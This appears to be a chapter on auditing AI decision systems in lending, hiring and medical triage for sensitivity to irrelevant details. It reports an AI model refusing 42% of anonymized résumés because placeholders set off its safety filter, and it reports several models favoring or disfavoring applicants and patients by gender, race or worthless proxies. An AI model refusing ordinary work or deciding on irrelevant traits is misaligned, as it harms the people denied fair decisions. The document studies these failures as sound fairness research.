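A model may react slightly to a detail that everyone agrees shouldn't count, so someone has to decide how large an effect is acceptable. In the earlier example, a lender submitted 1,000 loan files in two versions each. The decision differed in 60 pairs, 40 in favor of version A and 20 in favor of version B, for a net gap of 2 percentage points. The table shows how this result fares under five standards, using some further invented facts.

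| Standard | What else the lender knows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No change at all | Nothing more | Fails, because 60 decisions changed |
| No more change than the noise floor | 6% of decisions change when it resubmits identical files | Passes |
| A net gap within a margin fixed in advance | Its margin is 3 points | Unproven, because the true gap could be 3.3 points |
| No more sensitivity than competent humans | Its loan officers show a 3-point gap on the same files | Passes |
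| Reliance in proportion to evidence | The detail doesn't help to predict repayment | Fails |

### No change at all

Under the strictest standard, a system fails if an incidental detail changes even one decision. One reason to adopt this standard is that an applicant who lost a loan because of a hobby will find little comfort in how rarely that happens. Another is that it avoids arguments about where to set a threshold.

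Models can sometimes meet a standard of zero effect. In a side experiment by Wu and Xiao, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked patients using a prompt that gave the exact scoring rule and the weight of every field. Changing the fields that didn't belong in the rule had no effect on its choices. But institutions often use language models because they can't write down such a rule.

No finite test can prove that a model meets the standard. If an auditor finds no flips in 300 pairs, the true flip rate could still be 1%, since a model with that rate would pass about one such test in 20. Over a million applications, 1% is 10,000 people. A useless model can also pass, for instance by approving everyone.

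### No more change than a rerun

A more lenient standard is to compare the flip rate with the noise floor. Applicants already face that much randomness, so a detail that doesn't add to it arguably leaves them no worse off.

Comparing a detail's effect with the model's own noise floor gives erratic models an easier test. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured average noise floors from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. If a detail flipped 10% of decisions in each, the steadiest model would fail the test and the most erratic would pass.

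A flip rate at the noise floor can also hide a consistent gap. An institution that relies on this standard therefore needs to limit the noise floor itself and test separately whether the flips tend to go in one direction.

### A margin fixed in advance

An institution can instead decide before the test how large a net gap it would tolerate, then check whether the data rule out anything larger, as in the equivalence tests described earlier. The lender's estimate of 2 points is below its 3-point margin, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.3 points, so the lender would have to test more files before it could claim to meet its standard. This approach rightly puts the burden of proof on the institution, because a small, imprecise audit can't pass.

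Choosing the margin is harder, but one approach is to start from the number of people affected. Suppose a lender handles 100,000 applications a year and would tolerate at most 100 approvals lost to an irrelevant detail, a margin of 0.1 percentage points. If the decision flips in 6% of pairs, confirming that the gap is within that margin would take at least 160,000 pairs, even if the true gap were zero. A margin that seems fair may therefore be too small to test, and the lender would then have to keep the detail out of the decision or admit that it doesn't know whether the effect is acceptable.

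### What the four-fifths guideline lets through

US employers have long used a much looser margin. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of *adverse impact*, a disparity that may amount to disparate impact discrimination, if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. This guideline dates from 1978 and appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, discusses how to assess adverse impact in tools that use AI.

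Suppose a large employer's model screens 50,000 applicants from each of two groups and selects 24% of one and 22% of the other. The ratio is 22/24, or 0.92, which is above 0.8. But the model has selected 12,000 people from the first group and 11,000 from the second, and chance would almost never produce a gap of 1,000 with this many applicants. If the employer can take only 23,000 people in total, equal rates would move 500 places from the first group to the second. The guideline allows agencies to act on smaller differences that are both statistically and practically significant, so a ratio of 0.92 doesn't rule out action against the employer.

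The ratio can mislead in other ways. Selection rates of 90% and 73% pass despite a 17-point gap, while rates of 2% and 1.5% fail with a gap of only half a point. An employer who hires 6 of 25 applicants from one group and 4 of 25 from the other also fails, although luck could easily explain a difference of two people.

Some leeway makes sense when an employer compares groups of real applicants, because their qualifications may differ. In a paired test, both versions of a file have the same qualifications, so an auditor has little reason to apply the 20% allowance.

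The guideline may soon be repealed. The Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the framework behind it conflicts with Title VII, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The department also accused the EEOC of pressuring employers to consider race in hiring and promotions, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. The EEOC's agenda projected a final repeal in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Other agencies could keep using the guidelines after a repeal.

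### As steady as a competent human

The best argument for holding models to a human standard is that rejecting an imperfect model could leave applicants worse off if it reacts less to irrelevant details than the people it replaces. But it is hard to compare models and people fairly, as the physicians' apparent stability in the medical audits showed.

Human behavior can also be a poor standard. The racial gap that Kline and colleagues measured at large US employers is evidence of discrimination, so a model that reproduced the gap would be copying that discrimination. Some of those employers discriminated much more than others, so the standard depends heavily on which ones an auditor counts as competent.

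Testing people is still worthwhile because it can help locate the cause of a problem. Wu and Xiao point out that if human readers misread a field the same way a model does, the way the file displays the field is part of the cause. If they don't, developers may be able to train the fault out of the model.

### Reliance in proportion to evidence

The four standards above treat any effect of a detail as unwanted. That is reasonable for a hobby, but an insurer or a neighborhood may carry some information relevant to the decision. For those details, an auditor needs to know how much influence the information justifies.

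Wu and Xiao's study, introduced in the previous section, shows how to measure this. In August 2026, they had GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3.7-max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash choose which of two simulated patients to prioritize. In the main version, each patient had twelve numeric fields. Eight always helped determine the patient's true risk, and the other four were proxies whose values shifted with a group label that the models never saw.

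The researchers picked one patient in each pair as the target and replaced only that patient's proxy values, first with those the patient would have in one group, then with those for the other. The **proxy-specific effect** is the resulting change in the probability that the model picks the target:

effect = average over all pairs of [(Z₁₁ + Z₁₂)/2 − (Z₀₁ + Z₀₂)/2]

*Z* is 1 if the model picks the target and 0 if it doesn't. The first subscript is the group whose proxy values the target has, and the second is the order in which the prompt lists the two patients. If the model picks the target in both orders with the group 1 values but in only one order with the group 0 values, that pair contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The average over 99 pairs, in percentage points, measures how much the model relies on the proxies.

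The same replacement also changes the choices of two statistical references:

- **The full-information reference** uses the rule that generated the risks and always picks the patient at higher risk. If the proxies don't affect risk, its effect is exactly zero.
- **The reference learner** is a Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical model, fitted to the same 80 example patients that the language model sees. It shows how much reliance those examples support. Its effect can differ from zero even for worthless proxies, because a small sample can contain accidental patterns.

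The model relies too much on the proxies if its effect is clearly larger than the reference's, and too little if its effect is clearly smaller.

The researchers also ran a version without examples, but its prompt said that higher values meant greater severity, so a model that reacted to a worthless proxy might only have been following the prompt. The version with examples is the fairer test because it contained no such statement. When the proxies were worthless, the learner's effect averaged zero, but the effect was 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek, 25 for Qwen and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

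The researchers then raised the proxies' contribution to risk in steps, until it accounted for about a third of the variation. The table shows GPT-5.6 Terra's average response over two runs when they tested it again in October.

| Reliance the examples supported (points) | GPT-5.6 Terra's reliance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 21.2 | +21.2 |
| 4.0 | 26.3 | +22.3 |
| 13.1 | 31.3 | +18.2 |
| 23.2 | 28.0 | +4.8 |

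In this retest, GPT-5.6 Terra's reliance rose by about 2.8 points for every 10 that the examples supported, though the uncertainty is large. In the main comparison in August, the average rise across the four models was only about half a point per 10. With worthless proxies, GPT-5.6 Terra's effect was 29 points in August and 21 in October, so a single run of this model gives only a rough estimate.

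The comparison is slightly unfair to the language models. The researchers gave the regression the general form of the rule and the amount of noise in the examples, but the language models had to infer both. That could explain some failure to learn the right weights. It is a less convincing explanation of why all four models gave worthless fields so much weight, in a consistent direction.

### When 24 points is wrong and 21 is nearly right

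The size of an effect isn't enough to judge whether it is acceptable, as the two DeepSeek results in the previous section show. Its 24-point effect with worthless proxies was all excess, but its 21-point effect with the most informative proxies was only 2 points smaller than the examples supported.

DeepSeek had hardly changed its behavior, but the correct answer had changed and was now close to what DeepSeek was already doing. An auditor running an ordinary swap test would have seen two similar effects and had no way to tell that one was a serious error and the other was close to appropriate.

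Even the second result may make the model look better than it is. When the researchers sampled 20 answers per prompt from a later release, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, its effects were about 17 points with worthless proxies and 16 with informative ones, and the second figure is 7 points too low. The researchers had also raised the temperature, so they can't attribute the difference to the number of answers alone.

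When the order of the patients was reversed, DeepSeek also changed its choice in 41% of the unedited pairs in this experiment. Among the pairs where order didn't matter, its 24-point effect shrank to under 3 points. The worthless proxies therefore mostly affected pairs in which the model's choice already depended on order. Those patients would still be affected in practice, because a real prompt has to list one of them first.

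Checking accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem either. In one condition, the models' reliance on proxies differed by 16.7 points while their accuracy differed by only about two.

### Levels, codes and names

Part of the excess came from how the fields looked. In October, Wu and Xiao divided each worthless proxy into four bands and presented the same information with one of two sets of labels, "level 1" to "level 4" or arbitrary two-letter codes.

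| Model | Effect with ordered levels (points) | Effect with arbitrary codes | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

The GPT-5.6 Terra figures average two runs, and in one of them the levels had no more influence than the codes. The evidence is strongest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen. Apparently these models treat a higher level as a sign of greater need, even when the examples show no such connection. An auditor can easily test for this by replacing an ordered field with codes and checking whether the model relies on it less.

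Field names also mattered. When the prompt had no examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on the proxies 20.7 points less if they were named for social factors, such as "neighborhood care access", rather than biomarkers. The models may have learned to be careful with social information, or they may have read some names as signs of lower need. But when the prompt included 80 examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliance on the socially named fields rose from about −1 to 19 points. An audit should use the same field names, display and examples as the real system.

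### A test on hospital records

Also in October, Wu and Xiao tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real US hospital records from 1999 to 2008. The model chose which of two discharged patients a hospital should call first. The researchers based the correct answer on nine clinical fields that weakly predicted readmission within 30 days. They gave no weight to the patient's payer (usually an insurer) or source of admission.

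The prompt never showed race, but the researchers replaced these two fields with values that a similar patient of the other race would likely have. Over 1,200 pairs, the swap changed the model's choices by only 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. The swap had little effect even in 600 separate pairs with very similar risks, where an irrelevant field could most easily change the choice.

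This is reassuring about that particular replacement, but it is weak evidence of how the model treats insurance. Only 379 of the 1,200 targets got a new value in either field, and the researchers' indicator for the payer stayed the same in 1,158. In the previous section's insurer swap, they changed every target's payer and made it relevant, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices moved about four times as far as they should have. The average effect can therefore be near zero even if the model reacts strongly to a change that the test seldom made.

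The evidence standard also has limits that a better experiment wouldn't remove. It requires outcome data that measure the right thing, which arrest records, for example, may not do. A lender that gave race exactly the weight its predictive value supports would meet the standard and still break the law. Wu and Xiao accept this limit and leave it to others to decide whether an institution should use a field at all.

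### Are flips without a direction wrong too?

The net gap and the proxy-specific effect are both averages, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose again that 40 applicants lose an interview because of a hobby at the bottom of their résumés, and 40 others gain one. No group is worse off, but 40 people lost an interview for a reason no employer would defend.

A hiring decision swayed by an incidental detail seems arbitrary. Applicants with the same qualifications should get the same answer, and the employer gains nothing by treating them differently. But employers often make arbitrary choices, and it isn't clear that every one wrongs somebody. A manager who prefers candidates with neat handwriting, for example, may be foolish without violating anyone's rights.

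Creel and Hellman argued in 2022 that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't generally morally wrong in itself, but becomes a problem when one system repeats it everywhere. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of arbitrariness in machine learning, describes their concern as an "algorithmic leviathan" that standardizes a single outcome across a whole sector.

Sharing a model can make it much more likely that every bank rejects the same applicant. Suppose a stray detail gives a creditworthy applicant a 20% chance of rejection at each of five banks. If the banks decide independently, all five will reject about one such applicant in 3,000. If they share a model that always gives the same answer for the same applicant, all five will reject one in five.

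### One system, many rejections

Kyle Behm's case gives an idea of how this might feel. Behm applied for job after job without success, then learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells the story from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil.

The same person can be rejected repeatedly even when institutions use different models. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested different systems that shared some components. Shared training data reliably made the systems fail the same people more often. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so an audit of group averages could miss much of it. Consistent with this, Bone and colleagues later found that post-training increased the share of applicants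 whom different language models all rejected. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes repeated rejection as a severe bottleneck that can cut a person off from many opportunities at once. It also notes that few institutions can afford to build their own systems, which pushes them toward the same ones.

Hedden and Raghavan, however, argue that critics have exaggerated the problem. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. When firms share a ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the next one, so not every firm rejects the runner-up.

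In the simplest example, two firms each hire one of three candidates. If both firms use the same random ranking, a given candidate ends up jobless in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If each firm uses its own random ranking, the candidate ends up jobless in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, so the probability is one in three either way.

They also apply the argument to groups. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, employers who share one make it more likely that a whole group gets no jobs. If no algorithm is that extreme, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture of algorithms still could. Sharing may also help because auditors can trace bad outcomes to one ranking more easily than to the interaction of many.

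This is a strong reply for hiring, but it considers only one round. People apply for jobs repeatedly, and a single model could reject the same people each time, while a variety of models would spread the rejections across more people. The reply is weaker for loans, because a bank that turns down a creditworthy applicant may simply make one loan fewer instead of lending the money to someone else. For loans, the five-bank calculation would overstate the contrast only to the extent that real banks already make similar mistakes.

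Even where the number of places is fixed, sharing an algorithm can also lower the overall quality of decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can happen even when the shared algorithm is the most accurate choice for each employer separately. Different algorithms make different mistakes, so one firm may notice a good candidate whom another missed. Hedden and Raghavan accept this objection but reply that a single system could combine several algorithms and do at least as well, though they aren't sure this would be feasible in practice.

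### Close cases need some tie-breaker

Another defense of flips without a consistent direction is that many cases are nearly tied. If 100 equally good applicants compete for 50 interviews, something other than merit has to separate them, and choosing by hobby does no more harm than tossing a coin.

Letting an incidental detail break a tie is like holding a lottery only if the detail favors applicants at random. An applicant who loses one lottery has the same chance as everyone else in the next, but a hobby may count against the same applicant every time, and it may also correlate with class or sex. The employer probably doesn't know that the hobby broke the tie, so nobody can object to it.

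An employer could hold an open lottery among the near-ties instead. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel prefers randomization by individual firms to stop the same people from losing everywhere. But people may not accept a lottery. *Systemizing Multiplicity* cites evidence that users strongly dislike deliberate randomness in automated decisions. They may prefer a decision that comes with a reason, even if the reason is an excuse for an effectively random choice.

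The defense also fails if details change decisions that weren't close. In one of Wu and Xiao's smaller tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliance on worthless proxies was 31 points for pairs of patients with nearly equal risks and 29 points for pairs whose risks differed by 0.6 to 1 standard deviations, so the model wasn't merely breaking ties. Each figure covers only 20 pairs, though, and the prompt in this version of the test said that higher values meant greater severity. In another check, which didn't select pairs for small differences in risk, most gaps were wide enough for the relevant fields to settle the choice.

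### Stakes, reversibility and close calls

A single threshold for every decision would be too strict for some and too lax for others. If a model only decides which of two equally good résumés a recruiter reads first, an employer could reasonably accept a flip rate at the noise floor, provided the flips don't favor any group and the recruiter reads both résumés. The same flip rate would be alarming in a triage system that decides whether a child with breathing trouble waits.

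The direction of an error can matter as much as its frequency. A hospital might tolerate more unnecessary tests than missed emergencies, and so set a wider margin for ratings that become more urgent than for ratings that become less urgent. The wider margin still needs a limit, because moving too many patients up delays everyone else.

A larger effect is easier to accept when a decision can be reversed, but only if the review is independent of the first decision. A rejected loan applicant has a remedy if a person reviews the file afresh or another bank uses a different system. Sending the file back to the same model may only repeat the mistake. An appeal court can shorten a prison term but can't return the months already served, so a judge has reason to demand much greater stability from a sentencing tool before using it.

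A flip in a clear case is more serious than one in a near-tie, because an irrelevant detail has outweighed a substantial difference in merit or need. An auditor can use only the relevant information to sort the files by their distance from the cutoff, then report the flips for each band. The institution could aim for no flips in the clear cases and investigate each one it finds. In the close cases, it could allow flips up to a low noise floor, as long as the net gap stays within a narrow margin. It could also send high-stakes close cases to a person who hasn't seen the model's recommendation.

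## What reduces unwanted sensitivity?

An institution whose model reacts too strongly to an incidental detail can tell the model to ignore it, delete it from the file, ask for step-by-step reasoning, or impose a fixed rule. It can also average the results for several versions of the file, or edit the model itself. Telling the model to ignore the detail takes the least work, because it adds only a line or two to the prompt.

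### Telling the model to ignore the detail

Early results were encouraging. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. Without special instructions, the model favored women and non-white people and disfavored people over 60. Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal, or asking the model to decide as if the profile didn't mention protected characteristics, cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15. A score of that size would raise a 50% chance of approval to 54%. The new decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones, so the model hadn't simply started giving everyone the same answer.

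Instructions have worked less well in recent hiring tests. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored 60 Japanese résumés under 12 pairs of names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher out of 10 than those with men's names. Telling the models to disregard the name and not to infer gender from it made no meaningful difference overall. GPT-4o's preference for women shrank by about a quarter, while Llama 3.3 70B's grew slightly.

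In medicine, the results depend heavily on the model. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, gave six models two epilepsy cases, one about diagnosis and one about treatment, each with either an affluent man or a poor woman as the patient. Even at their highest reasoning settings, the models diagnosed the man correctly 58% of the time and the woman only 13%. Asking them to reconsider the case without its irrelevant facts narrowed the gap from 45 to 27 percentage points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment.

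Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses went from 70% correct for the man and 0% for the woman to 100% for both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's diagnoses stayed at 100% for the man but fell from 30% to 0% for the woman. Its gap in treatment accuracy between the two patients shrank from 80 points to 10, partly because it became less accurate about the man. The figures for single models are rough because they come from two cases and ten runs of each version, but they show why a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement.

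Users can instruct a model to work out what it would have decided without the detail. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models can do this. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, with and without the person's race and gender, and measured the difference between the answers in log-odds.

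| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Average distance from its answer without race and gender |
|---|---|
| None | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| Don't discriminate | 4.85 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced the differences between groups, though both models still favored Black people. But they also pushed the answers further from the ones the models gave without information about the person's race and gender. An audit that measured only the gap between groups would have missed this effect.

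### Realistic prompts bring the gaps back

Instructions can also work in a simple test and then fail in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four warnings against bias on models deciding whether to interview IT applicants. With a short prompt, the warnings kept racial and gender gaps close to zero.

The researchers then added text that an employer might include, such as a description of Meta's culture from its careers page. Even with the warnings still in place, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash now favored Black applicants over White ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap in Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. Every significant gap in the study favored Black applicants or women, and the largest was about 12 points. Deleting the language about diversity from Meta's text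 left gaps of similar size, so that language wasn't the cause.

The short prompt may have made the warnings look more effective than they were. With that prompt, the four open models accepted 86–95% of applicants, so there were few decisions a name could change. With realistic text, they accepted 40–83%. An employer that interviews one applicant in ten should therefore test its model at that acceptance rate.

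Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the racial gap in the three commercial models under the Meta prompt. It came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in that test, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

### Four prompts for emergency triage

The most detailed comparison of remedies is *EQUITRIAGE*, from May 2026. It covers 374,275 ratings by five models. The researchers built emergency cases from the records of a Boston hospital, gave each patient an invented first name, and made a second version with the other gender and a matching name. This produced 9,346 pairs. The models rated urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5 under four conditions:

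- **Plain.** The prompt asks an experienced triage nurse for a rating and a brief justification.
- **Fairness instruction.** The prompt adds that only clinical signs may count, and that age, gender, race and name must not.
- **Step by step.** The model works through the complaint, the vital signs and the expected resources before it gives a rating.
- **Blinded.** The prompt is the plain one, but software deletes the patient's name, age and gender from the file.

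The table shows the flip rate, with the net gap in parentheses. A positive gap means the model more often rated the woman as less urgent. The gaps are calculated from the published ratios.

| Model | Plain | Fairness instruction | Step by step | Blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% (+1.7) | 11.7% (+0.6) | 11.6% (0.0) | 0.5% (0.0) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% (−1.8) | 48.9% (−1.0) | 63.9% (−3.4) | 63.5% (−0.3) |
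| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% (+4.4) | 11.3% (+4.1) | 57.5% (+8.6) | 11.9% (0.0) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% (−0.5) | 34.3% (+0.8) | 46.9% (+0.9) | 13.5% (−0.5) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% (+0.5) | 38.1% (−4.2) | 46.9% (−3.5) | 4.8% (0.0) |

The fairness instruction reduced Gemini's net gap by about two-thirds with no loss of accuracy. It barely changed the gap for DeepSeek, which had the largest of any model. GPT-4.1 Nano had shown almost no gap, but with the instruction it rated men as less urgent noticeably more often than it did women.

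Step-by-step prompting did worst. It reduced agreement with the hospital's own ratings in all five models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement started between 0.44 and 0.60 and fell by between 0.13 and 0.59. Flip rates rose in four of the models. Gemini's flip rate stayed level only because the model now put 93% of patients in the most urgent category.

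The researchers think that listing risk factors led the models to treat each one as a reason for urgency. A technical fault might also explain the result, though this is conjecture. The software capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so some may have ended before the final rating, and the software might then have recorded another number as the rating, such as the "1" of the first step. The result concerns one prompt and models without built-in reasoning, so it doesn't contradict the drop in stereotyped associations that Apsel and Jones found when they switched on Claude Opus 4.1's reasoning.

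The bias was also worse in some groups of patients than the averages show. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs of chest pain cases and the man less urgent in only 10. Gemini's bias against women appeared mainly in older patients. A hospital that tests a remedy should therefore check the results for chest pain and older patients separately. Monitoring hospital admissions would not have revealed DeepSeek's bias, because men and women with the same rating had nearly the same chance of admission.

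### How to read the blinded results

The two versions of each case differ only in name and gender. Blinding, which removes both, makes the versions identical, so any remaining differences in rating must be noise. Blinding appears to have helped two models, left DeepSeek unchanged and made Nemotron worse. After blinding, Nemotron gave the same text different ratings 63.5% of the time, even at temperature 0, which makes it unfit for triage whether or not it is biased by gender.

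DeepSeek's flip rate barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.9%, but its net gap against women disappeared. The flips had probably been mostly noise from the start, with some real bias mixed in.

Deleting age as well as name and gender probably reduced accuracy somewhat. Agreement with the hospital's ratings fell by 0.01 for Gemini, 0.04 for Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano, 0.09 for DeepSeek and 0.23 for Nemotron. The researchers therefore tested files that kept the patient's age but not name or gender. In DeepSeek, the ratio of flips against women to flips against men was 2.15 with the full file, 1.25 with name and gender deleted, and 1.00 with age deleted too. They conclude that age accounts for part of the bias.

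That conclusion doesn't follow, because the ratios come from different comparisons. The 1.00 came from comparing two blinded files, and the 1.25 from comparing a blinded file with the original. The original still contained the name and gender, so the 1.25 can reflect bias in its rating. Once the name and gender are removed, a file that says only "59 years old" is the same for both versions and can't favor either. The test result is not a good reason for a hospital to hide age, which matters clinically.

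A further test changed the name and the stated gender separately. In DeepSeek, changing only the gender word and pronouns produced a net gap of about 2.4 points against women, a little over half of the full effect. Replacing the name with another of the same gender and race produced almost no gap. So hiding names from DeepSeek while leaving "female" in the file would leave much of the bias. The test didn't measure the effect of swapping only a man's name for a woman's.

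The Gemini results from this test are hard to interpret. Changing only the gender altered 19.2% of ratings and changing only the name altered 18.5%, yet changing both altered only 11.7%. The researchers suggest that the model's ratings are more stable when the name and gender match. But they used a different online service for the single changes than for the original ratings, which could explain many of the additional altered ratings.

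### What blinding leaves in the file

Removing a name works well when the name is the only clue. In the Japanese résumés, it eliminated nearly all of the preference for women. But after a privacy filter replaced every name with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the time, apparently because the placeholder set off its content safety filter. An employer that counted refusals as rejections would have harmed many of the applicants it meant to protect.

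Most files contain other clues. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. The models they asked to identify ethnicity and gender did so almost perfectly. Languages revealed ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed gender. When the researchers deleted the languages, Gemini 3 Flash's score for identifying ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect.

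The clues also affected decisions. Across 18 models, résumés with details typical of Chinese and White men generally did best, although the jobs required none of those details. Asking for a short explanation didn't reliably help, and in some models it widened the gaps. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real résumés may reveal less. But the language itself can be a clue. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender could still be inferred from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymization and gender-neutral rewording.

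An employer could delete languages and hobbies too, but some jobs require a second language. A triage model that isn't given the patient's sex may miss an ectopic pregnancy. Blinding works better for details that could never matter to the decision than for proxies that sometimes do.

If a model needs the full file for other tasks, a separate copy of the model can make the decision from a redacted version. Christian and Mazor had a fresh copy of each model answer from a redacted file, then showed that answer to the model that had seen the full file. Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer, and the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. Putting the redacted text into the same conversation and telling the model to forget the original was much less effective.

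Models are unreliable at redacting files and consulting a copy of themselves. Given the choice, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases after an instruction to ignore race and gender, and a third of its redacted files still contained gendered pronouns. Ordinary software should redact the file and send the request every time, though this adds a request and slows the answer.

### Fixed rules

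A rubric limits how a model can weigh details. The form and scoring program that Basu and Chakraborty tried reduced flips in most models, but irrelevant details can still affect items that call for judgment.

Rules also reduce flexibility. Under a loan rubric, a newly qualified surgeon with a signed contract might get the same employment score as someone with no job lined up. The lender could let staff override the rubric in such cases, but an incidental detail could then influence who gets an override, so an auditor would have to test those decisions too.

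### Averaging over versions and orders

An institution can have the model score a file once with each version of a detail and average the scores, instead of hiding the detail. Suppose a model values the qualifications of two applicants, Anna and Ben, at 70 points each. It adds 4 points for a woman's name and 2 for belonging to a women's football club, which only Anna lists. Averaging each applicant's scores under a man's and a woman's name gives Anna 74 and Ben 72, which removes the effect of the name but not of the club.

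| | Own name | Other's name | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's file | 76 | 72 | 74 |
| Ben's file | 70 | 74 | 72 |

Averaging cuts the gap from 6 points to 2. It removes the effect of the name, because every file now gets half of the bonus. The remaining 2 points come from the club, which is in both versions of Anna's file. To remove them, the employer would also have to swap the club, and decide what a man's equivalent would be.

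Averaging has also raised Ben's score from 70 to 72. If the cutoff is 71, he now gets an interview, so the employer needs to set the cutoff again.

Yes-or-no answers are harder to combine. If the model accepts Anna's file under one name and rejects it under the other, the two answers can't be averaged into a decision. For triage ratings, *EQUITRIAGE* proposes taking the more common of the two, but neither is more common when they differ, and the paper reports no results for the method. A hospital could use the more urgent rating, which would make triage more cautious overall, or ask a nurse to decide.

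The same method works for position effects. In the earlier example from Yin and colleagues, a model scored one candidate at 5 and another at 5.1, plus 0.2 for whichever came first. Averaged over both orders, the scores are 5.1 and 5.2, so the better candidate ranks first. Ten candidates can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, but ten rotations of the list put each candidate in every position once.

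Auditors need this precaution as much as employers do. *Beyond the Name* (2026) used nine open models to make 41,717 comparisons between résumés. When the models had to pick a winner, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, far below the four-fifths guideline. The forced-choice format and the position of the résumés caused this, not bias against a group. An employer that mistook the ratio for evidence of such bias might have spent months removing proxies that weren't the problem.

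Averaging requires a separate request for each version, so covering eight combinations of race and sex in two orders takes 16 requests instead of one. It also works only for details the institution has thought to vary.

### Editing the model's representation of an attribute

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove race and gender from the model's internal processing instead of from the file. Their method changes the model's hidden state, the numbers that each layer updates:

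1. Run the model on many prompts that differ in the person's race, and average the hidden states for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, the result is a direction, *u*, along which the model's representations of the two groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint, *m*, between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model reads a real file, move every hidden state to the midpoint:

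new state = old state − (*s* − *m*) × *u*

Here *s* is the state's position along the direction. If White applicants average 4 and Black applicants average 2, the edit sets *s* to 3 for every applicant and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The researchers made this edit in every layer, for race and gender together.

In four open models, the edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5, even with the realistic prompts where written warnings had failed. It also worked on a clue that remains when names are hidden. Some résumés mentioned an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others mentioned one at Georgetown or Emory. The models favored the Howard and Morehouse résumés, and the edit removed most of that preference, even though the researchers had built it from prompts that stated race or signaled it through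 names.

The edit only slightly reduced general ability in three of the models, whose scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7 points, and its acceptance rate under a realistic prompt rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting bias, which the researchers consider the main cause of such changes, can't explain all of this 13.5-point increase. If two equal-sized groups had acceptance rates 12 points apart, raising the lower rate to match the higher would raise the overall rate by only 6 points. The edit apparently made the model more lenient in general, so an employer would have to check whom it now accepts.

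Customers who reach a commercial model over the internet usually can't edit its hidden states, so for now this remedy is for developers and institutions that run open models. It also needs a separate direction for each attribute, and Karvonen and Marks covered only race (Black and White applicants) and gender (men and women). *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) applies a related technique to models that grade answers, to control biases caused by superficial features of the text.

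An edit that works in one model may also need rebuilding for another, because the racial signal that Tripathy and Buckmann studied worked in opposite directions in Gemma and Qwen2.5.

### Testing again after each change

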